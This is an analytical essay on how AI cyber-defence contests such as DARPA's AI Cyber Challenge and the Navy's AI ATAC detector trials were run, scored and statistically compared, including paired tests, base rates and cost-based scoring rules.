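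A system that stops on the third day deserves to lose points, because reliability matters to a buyer. But a crash is a poor basis for predicting how two products will compare a year later. A system gets the same zero whether it crashed or couldn't reason about complicated code, though the developers may fix the bug behind a crash in an afternoon and may need much longer to improve the system's reasoning.

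The teams also spent different amounts of their equal budgets. Kim and colleagues see a clear correlation between spending and performance, and the winner did spend the most and the last-placed team the least. The pattern disappears among the teams ranked between them, where Fuzzing Brain spent more than twice as much as Theori but scored 57 points fewer. Some of the low spending was probably a result of failure rather than a cause, because a system that stops working also stops buying computing time.

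Running the final again would help separate bad luck from weak technique. The organisers have released the systems, the challenges and the software that calculated the scores through AIxCC's *Open Source Archive*, so outsiders can check the arithmetic. Rerunning the systems is much harder because the teams built them around the contest's infrastructure. *OSS-CRS* (2026) describes a common platform meant to solve this problem. Its developers had moved only the winning system onto it, which then found 10 previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects. This is good evidence that the winner works outside the contest, but it doesn't show that it is better than the other six systems.

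### How Theori lost second place

Theori led Trail of Bits by seven points before the accuracy penalty. The penalty took 16.3 points from Theori, more than from any other team, and dropped it to third place, 8.7 points behind Trail of Bits. Second prize was $3 million and third was $1.5 million, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), so the penalty cost Theori $1.5 million.

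Only 44% of Theori's submissions counted as accurate, compared with 89% of Trail of Bits', but "inaccurate" covered more than wrong answers. If a system submitted two working patches for the same flaw, the organisers scored one and counted the other as inaccurate. Theori's rejected patches came mostly in bursts on one or two projects, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that its system was generating patches in parallel without removing duplicates properly. Many redundant patches would annoy a maintainer, but the organisers chose how heavily to penalise them, and Theori could have kept second place if it had lost no more than seven points.

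### Which flaws the systems should have solved

Zhang and colleagues ran standard techniques on every planted flaw to learn more about why systems missed some of them. If an ordinary tool can find a flaw that a sophisticated system missed, a lack of technical ability is less likely to be the cause of the miss.

To find flaws, they used fuzzing, which runs a program on many automatically varied inputs until one crashes it. They gave the fuzzer 16 processor cores and up to six hours, repeated each test three times and counted a flaw as found if any run succeeded. The fuzzer found 30 of the 40 flaws in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java, or 34 of 63 overall. For repair, they gave two AI agents the proof for each flaw and asked for a patch. Claude Code, a general coding tool, correctly patched 33 flaws, and MultiRetrieval, a simple patching agent from Team Atlanta's system, correctly patched 31.

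The researchers ran the fuzzer only on the parts of each project that they knew contained a flaw, while the contestants had to divide their resources among as many as 50 entry points. Because the test was easier than the contest, the results don't show that a fuzzer and a coding agent would have beaten most of the finalists. But they show that ordinary methods could find about half of the flaws, and Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that applied those methods reliably would have finished in the top three.

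Many of the easy flaws went unsolved for mundane reasons. Building Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, takes so much space that it could fill a system's disks. The build also used up most of the 30 minutes that Team Atlanta gave its patching agents for each flaw. Another flaw caused a crash only on the second run, so systems that checked each proof once discarded valid proofs, which the organisers would have run 100 times.

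Often nobody can tell which explanation applies, because teams chose which logs to upload, the logs weren't always in order, and each system combined several techniques. A low score is therefore weak evidence of low capability, even when the systems received identical inputs.

High scores are easier to interpret than low ones. DARPA reported that the finalists together found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. The fuzzer had missed 22 of the flaws they found. Each team also found at least one flaw that nobody had planted, 25 in all, so their abilities extended beyond the flaws the organisers had invented.

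### Patches that passed the checks but were wrong

The researchers tested the two reference agents' patches automatically. The patched program had to build, survive the original attack and pass its functional tests. Two reviewers then independently read the patches that passed. They rejected 20 of Claude Code's 53 (38%) and 26 of MultiRetrieval's 57 (46%).

Some patches hid the symptom without fixing the cause. For example, an agent might stop an endless loop by capping the number of repetitions, without fixing the reason it never ended. Other patches blocked one route to a flaw but left another open, or changed the program's behaviour in ways its tests didn't cover. One patch to an image library stopped the crash but produced the wrong colours along the edges of pictures. The agents used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early 2025 model. Newer models may make fewer mistakes, but the tests would be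 no better at catching those that remain.

The errors reversed the ranking of the two agents. MultiRetrieval led 57 to 53 on the automatic checks, but Claude Code led 33 to 31 after human review. Neither gap is large enough to show which agent is better, but a contest decided by the automatic checks would have given the prize to the agent with fewer correct patches.

The AI Cyber Challenge had stronger checks than these because it tested each patch against attacks from every team. *PatchIsland* (2026) reports that the organisers also validated patches by hand after the final. This kind of review takes time even on a small scale. Zhang and colleagues needed two person-weeks to check the output of two agents. The contest's ground truth for repairs therefore came partly from human judgement, so anyone arguing from precedent can't credit automated scoring alone.

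As in the Cyber Grand Challenge, only a failed check was conclusive. Detector contests face a similar problem with benign files, since a file that does nothing malicious when the organiser runs it may still act maliciously under different conditions. If the organiser labels such a file benign, a detector that correctly flags it will lose points for a false alarm.

### Judging alerts

The alert assessment was the part of the contest most like a detector test. The organisers sent the systems 13 reports like those from code-scanning tools, each describing a suspected flaw at a specific place in the code. Eight were valid and five were not, and the systems had to work out which were which. Unlike in ordinary detection, a system could spend hours investigating an alert and even try to build a working attack.

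42-b3yond-6ug judged 10 of the 13 alerts correctly and Shellphish 9. Chance could easily account for a difference of one alert. The 95% confidence interval for 10 out of 13 runs from about 50% to 92%, and for 9 out of 13 from about 42% to 87%. A program that called every alert valid would have got 8 right. Someone tossing a coin for each alert would get at least 9 right about 13% of the time.

A test this small can fail to show even large differences in ability. Suppose one system is right 80% of the time and another 60%, and their errors are unrelated. The better system would tie or lose almost one contest in five. The organisers would have needed roughly 500 alerts to distinguish reliably between systems with true accuracies of 77% and 69%, the rates these two teams recorded. Separate error rates would be even less precise, because each of the five invalid alerts changes the false positive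 rate by 20 percentage points.

Some systems abstained, which made the comparison harder. Those from Team Atlanta, Trail of Bits and Fuzzing Brain called an alert valid when they had evidence for it, usually a working attack, and otherwise gave no verdict. The scoring did not reward this caution. A correct guess earned at least half a point, while a wrong one earned zero and slightly lowered the accuracy multiplier. For a system with five accurate submissions worth 20 points on a project, the lower multiplier reduced the score by about 0.02 points.

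A detector normally lets through any file it doesn't flag, so its silence counts as a verdict. The last column below likewise counts a team's silence on an alert as a verdict of "invalid". The first two teams are assumed to have judged all 13 alerts. The column omits Theori, which revised its verdicts as it found more evidence, and Lacrosse, which scored nothing.

| Team | Correct, of alerts judged | Contest points | Correct out of 13 if silence means "invalid" |
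|---|---|---|---|
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 10 of 13 | 9.7 | 10 |
| Shellphish | 9 of 13 | 8.5 | 9 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 7 of 7 | 6.2 | 12 |
| Team Atlanta | 6 of 8 | 6.0 | 9 |
| Trail of Bits | 1 of 1 | 1.0 | 6 |

Fuzzing Brain came third on this task under the contest's rules. Scored like a detector, it would have come first, with a recall of 7 out of 8 and no false positives. Its list of awards, *Our Key Achievements*, includes one for accuracy above 80% on the alerts. That figure is correct for the alerts it answered, but would be wrong if each unanswered alert counted as an error.

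Trail of Bits is harder to classify under any rule. It answered one alert correctly, but its system stopped working less than halfway through the contest's phases. It may have left some alerts unanswered out of caution and others because its system was no longer running.

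## How competing detectors are given identical inputs

The AI Cyber Challenge gave its entrants 13 alerts to judge, far too few for a ranking. In the US Navy's first contest for detectors, each product judged 100,000 files. That contest began a series called Artificial Intelligence Applications to Autonomous Cybersecurity (AI ATAC). Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a Department of Energy research centre, did the testing. The first two AI ATAC contests are good evidence on the third premise, because the laboratory had to deliver the same workload to rival products and turn their different responses into comparable verdicts.

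### Entrants and prizes

The Navy opened the first contest in July 2019 and offered $100,000 for first place and $50,000 for second. According to the U.S. Navy's *NAVWAR Enterprise Launches Artificial Intelligence Prize Challenge* (2019), any US citizen or permanent resident could enter by submitting a paper and a working endpoint detector, which runs on the computer it protects. The Navy hoped to reach people outside its usual suppliers. In Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *ORNL researchers help Navy as battle shifts from sea to cyberspace* (2019), Justin Beaver, who led the laboratory's cybersecurity research group, said an entrant could be a university or "somebody sitting in a garage". But the entrants in the published results were all prominent vendors.

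The laboratory's two papers on the contest count the entrants differently. *Assembling a Cyber Range* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) reports more than a dozen submissions, several of which combined software with hardware, while *AI ATAC 1* reports four commercial entrants. The laboratory tested four more products for comparison: two signature-based detectors as baselines, a network detector and a stand-alone classification algorithm.

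Neither paper explains why the counts differ. The larger count may include entries the organisers screened out, or treat Windows and Linux versions as separate submissions. The running times suggest the papers describe different sets of tests. Nichols and colleagues give 16 hours per tool and about three weeks in all, enough for some 30 runs if the machines ran continuously. The other paper gives 15 hours per tool and five days in all, enough for exactly eight runs.

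In March 2020 the U.S. Navy awarded FireEye first prize and Elastic second prize in the first contest (U.S. Navy, *NAVWAR Enterprise Announces Winners of Artificial Intelligence Prize Challenge*, 2020). FireEye also won $500,000 in the second contest, which was for detectors that watch network traffic. Splunk won $750,000 in the third, which was for software that helps analysts run investigations.

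### How the laboratory tested 100,000 files

Most of the 50,000 malicious files came from VirusShare, a public malware archive, and about 1,000 were zero-day samples, which no detector could have seen before. The researchers took the benign files from popular download sites.

They installed each product, with its vendor's help, on a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer that runs as a program on a larger one. They then made about 2,000 copies of that machine across 16 servers. Each trial tested one product on one file:

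1. The control software reset a virtual machine to a saved state in which the detector was running and had not yet seen any test file.
2. The virtual machine downloaded the file from a server inside the laboratory.
3. The software waited about 90 seconds, so that the detector could examine the file before it ran.
4. The software ran the file and waited again, so that the detector could observe what it did.
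5. The software collected the results and shut the machine down.

The reset stopped one file from affecting the test of the next. Without it, a malicious file could have disabled the detector, which would then have missed everything that followed. The order of the files therefore made no difference to a detector that ran entirely on the virtual machine. But one product also relied on a central appliance, and resetting the virtual machines alone would not have cleared anything stored there.

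Testing eight products on the same 100,000 files required 800,000 trials of about three minutes each, which would have taken four and a half years one file at a time. The researchers ran 2,000 machines in parallel, cutting this to 15 hours per product. Beforehand, they ran about 1,500 representative files through each product to catch faulty installations.

Running so many machines at once made the timing less exact. The researchers had planned to wait 60 seconds before running each file, but each control process checked about 20 machines in turn. A machine that became ready just after its check had to wait for the next round, which raised the average wait to 90 seconds. The heavy load also made some clocks drift, and the researchers corrected for this when they calculated the scores. The products received identical files but didn't have exactly the same time to examine each one. Random delays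 would largely average out over 100,000 trials, so the differences probably had little effect on recall.

A more serious problem was that much of the malware may not have done anything malicious. Many malicious programs stay inactive unless certain conditions are met, and the researchers made little effort to provide those conditions. They opened each document in the usual program for its type and ran executable programs without any special instructions. Although every product received the same files, inactive malware would have put some products at a greater disadvantage than others. A detector that recognises malicious code could still flag an inactive file, but one that relies on behaviour would have no malicious behaviour to detect.

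The labels were also less certain than the Cyber Grand Challenge's proofs of vulnerability. The researchers labeled files as malicious or benign by their source and did not check each label. Wrong labels can still distort a comparison when every product is given the same ones. Suppose one in ten of the "malicious" files is actually harmless. Detector A flags 60% of the real malware and none of the harmless files, while detector B flags 58% of the real malware and half of the harmless files. Detector A is better on both counts, but its measured recall is 54% and B's is about 57%.

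### One stream of traffic for a dozen tools

For the second contest, Nichols and colleagues received about a dozen tools, most of them hardware devices, and tested them all at the same time. Professional penetration testers, who break into systems with permission, attacked vulnerable machines in the laboratory, and automated programs launched more attacks. A network switch in "tap aggregation" mode combined the resulting traffic and sent an identical copy to every tool. A tap lets a tool read traffic but not change it.

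The researchers mixed the attacks into real background traffic that averaged 1.25 gigabits per second, or about 13.5 terabytes a day. In some tests they quadrupled the background traffic to see whether the tools missed more attacks under load. They also varied how stealthy the attacks were and included some that the tools could not have encountered before.

Real traffic is more varied than anything the researchers could have written by hand, but its labels are less certain because it may contain attacks that nobody has noticed. If a tool detects one, the organisers may count a correct alert as a false alarm.

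Most of the tools needed several weeks to learn what normal traffic looked like on this network before they could recognise anything unusual. They all learned from the same traffic over the same period. The laboratory also recorded the traffic, and its main storage system holds about 500 terabytes, enough for roughly 37 days of traffic at the average rate. In principle, the researchers could replay the same training period and attacks to a product that arrived after the contest.

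The researchers gave each tool its own isolated connection for reporting alerts and its own copy of Splunk, a program that collects and searches logs. If the tools had shared one copy, an entrant could have flooded it with messages and delayed its rivals' alerts. Time to detection counted towards the score, so a delay could have cost a rival money.

### Removing the clues

An ML-based detector can score well on a test by relying on patterns unrelated to the attacks themselves. If every attack in the test comes from a machine that never sends email, for example, the detector can flag machines that never send email, which would be worthless in real use. Nichols and colleagues therefore tried to ensure that malicious inputs differed from benign ones only in the malicious activity itself.

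If all the spreadsheets in a test are malicious, a detector can flag them by file type without opening them. The researchers sorted the benign and malicious files into the same types and tried to match the mix found on VirusTotal, a website that runs submitted files through dozens of commercial detectors. They couldn't find enough benign files of certain types, so type remained a partial clue. Other clues may have remained because the benign and malicious files came from different places. The products could not learn these clues during the test, because the contest's rules required vendors to train them before submission and the products received no correct answers during the test. A vendor that had trained its product on files from the same sources might still have benefited.

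Clues were a greater danger in the second contest because the tools spent weeks studying the network, and a machine that first appeared when the attacks began would have stood out immediately. The researchers built about 400 machines, gave them addresses scattered among those in the background traffic, and had them log in, exchange mail and visit common websites. They sent their own commands and measurements through separate network cards to keep this traffic from reaching the tools. They also had to route messages between virtual machines through a physical switch. Otherwise VMware, which ran the virtual machines, would have passed some messages directly from one to another, where the tap couldn't copy them.

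*D2U* (2021) appears to describe the system that imitated the users. Every half second, its developers recorded which application was at the front of a person's screen. They then trained statistical models to generate new sequences of activity that resembled the recorded ones. The simplest models switched between applications far too often and did not account for the time of day. The best ones first chose a pattern of activity for each hour, then an application, then how long to stay in it.

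There is little evidence that the emulated users were realistic. The developers judged them mainly by looking at charts, and they present results for only one person, recorded on 42 days. They modelled the order in which people use applications, not the resulting network traffic, which is what the detectors received. A detector might have found a difference between the emulated and real users that the researchers had missed, and could then have narrowed its search for attacks from the whole network to about 400 machines.

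### What shared files add to the statistics

Identical inputs are fairer to the entrants, and they also make a contest much better at detecting small differences. Imagine that detector A has a recall of 50% and detector B 51%, each measured on 10,000 malicious files. If the organiser drew a separate sample for each detector, the usual test divides the difference by its standard error:

z = 0.01 ÷ √(0.50 × 0.50 / 10,000 + 0.51 × 0.49 / 10,000) ≈ 1.4

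Two equally good detectors would differ by at least this much about one time in six, so the result is weak evidence that B is better.

Now suppose both detectors receive the same 10,000 files, with these results:

| | B flags the file | B misses the file | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flags the file | 4,800 | 200 | 5,000 |
| A misses the file | 300 | 4,700 | 5,000 |
| Total | 5,100 | 4,900 | 10,000 |

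The recalls are still 50% and 51%. But the detectors agree on 9,500 files, and those files reveal nothing about which one is better. Only the 500 disagreements matter. If the detectors were equally good, each disagreement would be like a coin toss, and B would win about 250. It actually wins 300. The standard test for paired results of this kind, McNemar's test, gives:

z = (300 − 200) ÷ √(300 + 200) ≈ 4.5

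A gap this large would occur by chance less than once in 100,000 tries. If each detector were given a separate sample, the organiser would need about 100,000 files per detector to get equally strong evidence, ten times as many as with a shared sample.

The gain comes from how often the detectors agree. If their verdicts were unrelated, they would disagree on about 5,000 files, and z would fall back to 1.4. Some products are certain to agree often because they share technology. *Malware Protection Test* (2026), by the security testing company AV-Comparatives, notes that three products use Bitdefender's engine and that Norton and AVG both use Avast's. For such products, a shared set of files is by far the best way to measure the effect of their remaining differences.

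The paper on the first Navy contest has no paired test, and it doesn't report how often each pair of products disagreed. Its samples were large enough that this hardly matters for judging whether a difference in recall is due to chance. Two of the anonymous entrants had recalls of 44.8% and 45.8%, and with 50,000 malicious files even the weaker, unpaired test gives a z of about 3.2. This assumes that the files are independent of one another. If many of them are variants of the same malware, a detector will tend to catch or miss them together, and the test provides less evidence than it would with 50,000 independent files.

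### Why a few attack campaigns aren't enough

Independence is a much bigger problem in network tests. The second Navy contest measured how much of each campaign a tool could uncover. A campaign is a series of steps towards a goal, such as scanning a network, breaking into one machine and moving on to others. It can generate millions of packets, but these are not independent tests, because a tool that detects the intruder's first connection may easily recognise the rest.

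Suppose a contest has 10 campaigns of 20 steps each. That makes 200 steps, but they are worth far fewer independent observations. If the correlation between results for steps in the same campaign is 0.5, the effective number is:

200 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.5) ≈ 19

Sharing the inputs can't make up for a sample this small. If two tools disagree about only four campaigns and one of them wins three, the result is no more surprising than three heads in four coin tosses. If the tools were equally good, one or the other would still win all four one time in eight. Even if one tool won every disagreement, there would have to be at least six for the result to meet the usual 5% standard for statistical significance.

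Comparing many tools makes this worse. A dozen tools form 66 pairs. If all were equally good and the organiser tested every pair at the 5% level, about three pairs would appear to differ by chance.

Nichols and colleagues don't say how many campaigns they ran. Such tests often use few because each campaign takes skilled people a long time to prepare. Bridges and Oesch counted only four attack scenarios in two early rounds of evaluations by MITRE, a non-profit research organisation. Adding another week of background traffic gives the organiser a better estimate of false alarms but no new information about how well the tools detect attacks. To measure detection better, the organiser needs more campaigns that differ from one another.

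### What mirroring leaves unequal

Vendors helped install and configure the products in the first contest. This prevents a product from losing because of poor setup, but it means the contest tests the settings a vendor's experts choose for a contest, and a buyer may need different ones. SecurityWeek, reporting on MITRE's 2025 evaluation, quotes a warning that a vendor boasting of a perfect result may have turned on settings that would be unrealistic in normal use.

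Configuration matters even more when people operate the product. In *Testing SOAR Tools in Use* (2022), a study of the third Navy contest, Bridges, Rice and colleagues had 24 participants, most of them from Navy security centres, investigate incidents with six products. They found it extremely important to configure each product for the security centre that would use it. Participants also did slightly worse, on average, with the products they preferred. Although the researchers could give everyone the same incidents, they couldn't keep the operator and the operator's state of mind constant across products.

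Equal training time can also favour detectors that learn quickly. One network detector might learn all it can in two weeks, while another would keep improving for three months. Giving both four weeks favours the first, though a buyer who plans to keep a product for five years might reasonably prefer the second.

In the first contest, the laboratory blocked all internet access, so vendors couldn't update their products after submitting them, and the products couldn't send files elsewhere for analysis. This helped to keep the test identical for everyone, because the laboratory tested the products one after another. If the first product had sent a zero-day sample to its vendor, the vendor could have shared it with others, and a later product might have recognised it.

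But it also excluded detectors that depend on a cloud service, as Bridges and Oesch's earlier test had. AV-Comparatives can measure what such detectors lose offline. In its March 2026 test, it scanned the same files with each product offline and then online, and then, with the cloud service available, ran any files the product had missed. A forum post in *AV-Comparatives Consumer Malware Protection Test March 2026* quotes the results for one product, Panda. It detected 56.1% of the files offline and 88.2% online, and it protected the computer from 99.17% once the remaining files had run. A contest held offline would measure only offline detection.

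Offline detection may be the right thing to measure for some buyers. AV-Comparatives also certifies products for industrial control systems by testing them entirely offline, and a ship at sea may lose its connection just when it needs protection. But for an office that is always online, the offline score could rank the products incorrectly.

Products that block attacks are hard to test on a shared stream of traffic. In the first contest, every product had its own virtual machines, so it could quarantine a file without affecting the others. In the second, the tools received only copies of the traffic, so an attack would continue even if a tool spotted the intruder's first step and would have cut the connection. The tool could then gain or lose points for later steps it would have prevented. Giving each tool its own network would solve this, but the tools would no longer receive identical traffic.

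### Detectors that use hosted language models

Many newer defences, like the agents the US Army sought in 2026, are harder to fit into this design. A detector built on a hosted language model sends a description of a file or an alert to the model provider's servers and receives a judgement. Such a detector could not have worked under the first Navy contest's rules.

An organiser could ask the vendor to install the model inside the laboratory. Oak Ridge connected vendors' own equipment to its test network, but a provider may be unwilling to hand over a valuable model, and a version small enough to move may not be the one customers use. Alternatively, the organiser could let the product connect to the provider's model remotely. The test files would then leave the organiser's control and might not be new to the next entrant. The provider might also change the model during the contest. To limit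 both risks, the organiser could test every product at the same time and require each provider to commit to one version of its model in advance.

Even a fixed version of a language model may give different answers to the same question. A model usually generates each word partly at random. Even with that randomness turned off, small differences in how busy servers group their calculations can change the result. Resetting a virtual machine doesn't remove this variation, because it arises on the provider's servers.

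Variation between runs removes much of the statistical gain from sharing files. If the two detectors that disagreed on 500 of 10,000 files each reversed their verdicts on a random 5% of files in every run, they would disagree on about 1,355 files, and the expected gap between them would shrink from 100 files to 90. This would lower z from 4.5 to about 2.4. Running each detector five times on every file and comparing the averages would bring z back up to about 3.7, but it would require five times as much testing, and the provider may charge for every request.

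Repeated runs would also show whether a detector misses the same files every time. A detector that always flags the same half of the malware has a recall of 50%, and so does one that flags every malicious file half the time. An attacker who can try again will eventually find malware that the first detector always misses and keep using it, but would risk detection on every attempt against the second. The first Navy contest gave each product only one trial per file, so it could not have distinguished between these detectors.

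Agents that investigate for themselves make it even harder to give competitors identical inputs. One agent may respond to an alert by asking for login records, while another asks for a copy of the suspicious program. The organiser can give both the same alert but must then be ready to answer their different requests. In the second Navy contest, the tools received only network traffic, without logs or user account records. Those rules made the inputs easy to copy, but they would have prevented an agent from using much of its ability.

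### Named winners and anonymous scores

The Navy's announcements name the winning products but give no error rates. Those are in the research papers, which do not name the products. The contest's rules barred *AI ATAC 1* from disclosing which products or vendors it evaluated, so it calls the four entrants Tool 1 to Tool 4.

Because the paper can't name the product behind each score, its results are much less useful to buyers other than the Navy. They can learn that FireEye's product won, but not how many malicious files it missed or how close the runner-up came. Someone who already owns a product can't find out whether it did badly or never entered. Buyers also can't weight the results to suit their own needs. An organisation that receives mostly PDF files can see how well the anonymous products detected malicious PDFs, but not which product did best. The laboratory did tell the Navy which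 entrants had scored best.

Anonymity helps to persuade vendors to take part. Bridges and Oesch obtained licences from four vendors only by agreeing to keep them anonymous. MITRE, which regularly evaluates security products, does name vendors. In 2025 it named all 11 participants and published their results without ranking them. Participation had fallen from 19 vendors the year before, according to Forrester's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, and Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne did not take part. These three companies said that the evaluation took too many resources, so publicity may have had nothing to do with it, but buyers could not use the 2025 results to compare the three companies' products.

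An organiser could keep entries anonymous during a contest and let each vendor decide afterwards whether to publish its results. Vendors with poor results would probably decline, so the published scores would make the products on the market look better than they are.

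## How the scoring rule decides the ranking

Testing detectors on the same files gives an organiser several measurements of each product but doesn't rank the products. In the Navy's first contest, four ML-based products competed for the prizes. According to *AI ATAC 1*, Tool 3 had the highest recall of the four, Tool 4 had the highest precision, and Tool 2 was the fastest and used the least computing power. To name a winner, the organiser must decide how many false alarms are as bad as one missed attack, and how much delay and computing power matter.

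An ML-based detector typically gives each file a score and raises an alert when the score passes a threshold set by the vendor. Lowering the threshold catches more malware but also flags more benign files. Two equally good models can therefore have different recall and precision simply because their vendors chose different thresholds.

### Putting a price on each outcome

Iannacone and Bridges (2019), in *Quantifiable & Comparable Evaluations of Cyber Defensive Capabilities*, proposed converting all these measurements into dollars:

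total cost = attack damage + setup + running costs + triage + response

Triage is the work of finding out whether an alert is real, and response is the work of cleaning up after a real attack. The longer an attack goes undetected, the more damage it does. The researchers model this with an S-curve, which starts near zero, climbs steeply and then levels off:

damage after t minutes = b × e^(−α/t²)

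Here b is the most damage the attack can do, and α determines how long the damage takes to build up.

They prepared the model for a contest planned by the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for US intelligence agencies. Detectors would read the security logs of six isolated virtual environments for an hour, during which up to 12 attacks would take place. An attack could do up to $14,800 of damage, half of it within five minutes. Each alert would cost $80 to triage and each detected attack $400 to clean up. Entrants would also pay $150 for every megabyte of data their detectors used.

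Iannacone and Bridges tried the rule on simulated detectors. The table shows the three with the lowest costs, calculated for an hour containing 12 attacks. Time-weighted recall comes from an earlier method that gives more credit for early detection.

| Simulated detector | Time to detect | Recall | Precision | Time-weighted recall | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low data, medium speed | 90 seconds | 100% | 18.5% | 92.2% | $11,010 |
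| High data, medium speed | 90 seconds | 100% | 23.1% | 92.2% | $12,340 |
| High data, high speed | 15 seconds | 100% | 23.1% | 98.7% | $12,260 |

The detectors behave the same way under all three scoring rules, but their ranking changes. The two high-data detectors tie for first place on recall and precision, while the high-speed detector wins outright when recall is time-weighted. The low-data detector wins on cost, although it raises more false alarms and is six times slower than the fastest detector.

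The cost ranking depends heavily on the price of data. Iannacone and Bridges estimated that handling and storing a gigabyte costs about $3.40, then multiplied this by 43,800 because the contest packed roughly a year's worth of attacks into an hour. Without the multiplier, data would have cost almost nothing by comparison. If they had charged less than about $71 per megabyte, the high-speed detector would have won. An organiser can't look up the correct price, since it depends on the contest's artificial timescale.

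The researchers also simulated some crude strategies to see whether an entrant could exploit the rule. They knew of Team Shellphish's estimate that a system doing nothing would have come third in the Cyber Grand Challenge. Under their own rule, doing nothing cost $159,093 in the hour with 12 attacks, far more than any of the detectors above. Any organiser can run such a test before announcing a scoring rule.

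### The Navy's settings

The U.S. Navy used a "cost-benefit framework" to choose the winner of its first contest. The version in *AI ATAC 1* has these charges for each file:

| Outcome | Charge |
|---|---|
| Benign file, no alert | $0 |
| Benign file, false alarm | $35.05 |
| Malicious file, caught before it runs | Close to $0 |
| Malicious file, caught after it starts running | Damage so far, plus $35.05 for triage and $140 for response |
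| Malicious file, missed | $1,000 |

The triage charge covers half an hour of an analyst's time at $70 an hour, plus five cents for storing the alert. The response charge covers two hours. Damage follows an S-curve that stays low until the file runs, rises fastest a minute later and levels off at $1,000. The researchers assumed that a detector would quarantine any malicious file it caught before the file ran, so they charged nothing for triage or response in that case.

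They then scaled the results up to a year's use on one computer. Logs from about 30 machines suggested that a computer encounters 50,000 files a year. An earlier study of files on real machines had found that 1.16% were malicious, which gives 580 malicious files and 49,420 benign ones. The researchers added the cost of setting up the product and of the computing power it used. For Tool 3, the calculation is:

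$12 setup + $3,291 computing + (580 × $494.54) + (49,420 × $0.0231) ≈ $291,280

The full results include the laboratory's two signature-based baselines:

| Product | Recall | Precision | Median time to detect | Cost per machine per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 44.8% | 99.14% | 33 seconds | $332,499 |
| Tool 2 | 46.8% | 99.80% | 0 seconds | $311,636 |
| Tool 3 | 50.6% | 99.87% | 1 second | $291,279 |
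| Tool 4 | 45.8% | 99.98% | 55 seconds | $332,505 |
| Baseline 1 (signature-based) | 48.7% | 99.97% | 99 seconds | $357,422 |
| Baseline 2 (signature-based) | 64.9% | 99.92% | 4 seconds | $206,263 |

Baseline 2 cost the least, $85,016 less than the cheapest entrant. But it was not competing for the prize, and the contest was open only to detectors that used machine learning. A buyer who saw only the list of winners would not learn that an older kind of product had beaten them all under the Navy's scoring rule.

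Missed malware accounts for about 98% of Tool 3's cost, so the formula comes close to ranking the products by recall. The main exception is Baseline 1, which had the third-highest recall of the six but cost the most, apparently because it didn't examine files until they ran. It therefore incurred triage and response charges, as well as some damage, of about $209 for each malicious file it caught, compared with less than $2 for Tool 3. If Baseline 1 had caught the same files before they ran, it would have cost about $299,000 and come third.

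Tool 1 beat Tool 4 by only $6. Tool 4 caught more malware and raised fewer false alarms, but it used about three times as much computing power. The researchers priced computing power at a third of what cloud companies charge, to remove the companies' profit. If they had used a quarter, Tool 4 would have beaten Tool 1 by about $500. Only first and second place won prizes, so this difference didn't affect any payout, but a similar gap at the top would have decided who got $100,000.

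### False alarms at a realistic base rate

All six products had a precision above 99% in the test, but half the test files were malicious, and precision falls with the base rate. If b is the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate, then:

precision = (b × r) ÷ (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Tool 1 flagged about 0.39% of the benign files and Tool 3 about 0.066%. The table applies these rates to a year's files on one machine:

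| | Correct alerts | False alarms | Precision in the test | Precision at a 1.16% base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1 | 260 | 193 | 99.1% | 57% |
| Tool 3 | 294 | 33 | 99.9% | 90% |

A difference of less than one percentage point in the test becomes 33 points in use. An analyst could generally trust an alert from Tool 3, but more than two in five of Tool 1's alerts would be false.

The cost model uses the realistic base rate but still gives false alarms little weight. They account for only $6,755 of Tool 1's cost, or about 2%, because one missed file costs as much as 29 false alarms. Under these charges, a detector should flag any file that has more than about a 3.4% chance of being malicious, because the expected damage from missing it would exceed the expected cost of a false alarm. The entrants' near-perfect precision suggests that their makers had set them up for customers to whom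 false alarms matter much more than they did under the scoring rule.

Those customers may have good reason. On a network of 10,000 machines, the size the researchers assumed when dividing up hardware costs, Tool 1 would produce about 5,300 false alarms a day if every machine encountered different files. At half an hour each, those alarms would take more than 2,600 hours of work. Iannacone and Bridges quote an assessment from a 1998 DARPA evaluation that even hundreds of false alarms a day can make a detector almost unusable, because analysts stop believing the alerts. A fixed charge of $35.05 per false alarm can't account for this, because the thousandth false alarm of the day may cause analysts to overlook a real attack.

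### When zero-days do more damage

The Navy's settings capped the damage from every malicious file at $1,000, whether it was a well-known virus or a zero-day sample. This favoured Baseline 2, which did well on public malware but caught only 4.4% of the zero-day samples, while Tool 3 caught 38.1%. An attacker who puts effort into writing new malware may also have a more valuable target, so a missed zero-day could do much more damage than a missed well-known virus.

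*AI ATAC 1* reports that ML-based tools begin to beat both baselines if 1% of malware is zero-day and each zero-day can do about $35,500 of damage. A rough calculation gives a similar figure. One per cent of 580 malicious files is about 6 zero-days a year. Tool 3 would catch about two more of these than Baseline 2, and those two would have to make up for the whole difference in cost:

$85,016 ÷ (6 × (0.381 − 0.044)) ≈ $42,000

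This simplified estimate ignores how quickly each product detected the zero-days, and it starts from totals that already charge for zero-days as if they were ordinary malware. But it shows where the reversal comes from. The threshold would halve to about $21,000 if 2% of malware were zero-day, and rise to about $420,000 if only 0.1% were.

By the same method, Tools 1 and 2 would overtake Baseline 2 once zero-days cost around $50,000 each, and Tool 4 would do so at about $90,000. Tool 1 was the best of the four at catching zero-days, so it would become the cheapest product of all if each one cost more than about $93,000. Baseline 2, Tool 3 or Tool 1 could therefore come first, depending on the cost of a zero-day, which nobody has measured.

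### Doubts about the cost inputs

At $291,279 per machine, a network of 10,000 machines protected by Tool 3 would cost $2.9 billion a year, which is unrealistic. The researchers acknowledge that their totals seem high and suggest several reasons. Attack damage is hard to estimate, and the test malware may have been harder to detect than what most users encounter. The researchers also describe their settings as a worst case because the model treats every malicious file as new to the machine's whole organisation, whereas modern products can block a file everywhere once they have detected it on one computer.

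Wrong prices can change the ranking even when every tool is scored with the same ones, as the zero-day example shows. Iannacone and Bridges had argued that in a comparison of similar tools, the dollar totals may be wrong but the ranking will still be accurate. That is true if one tool is better in every respect, or if all the prices are wrong by the same factor.

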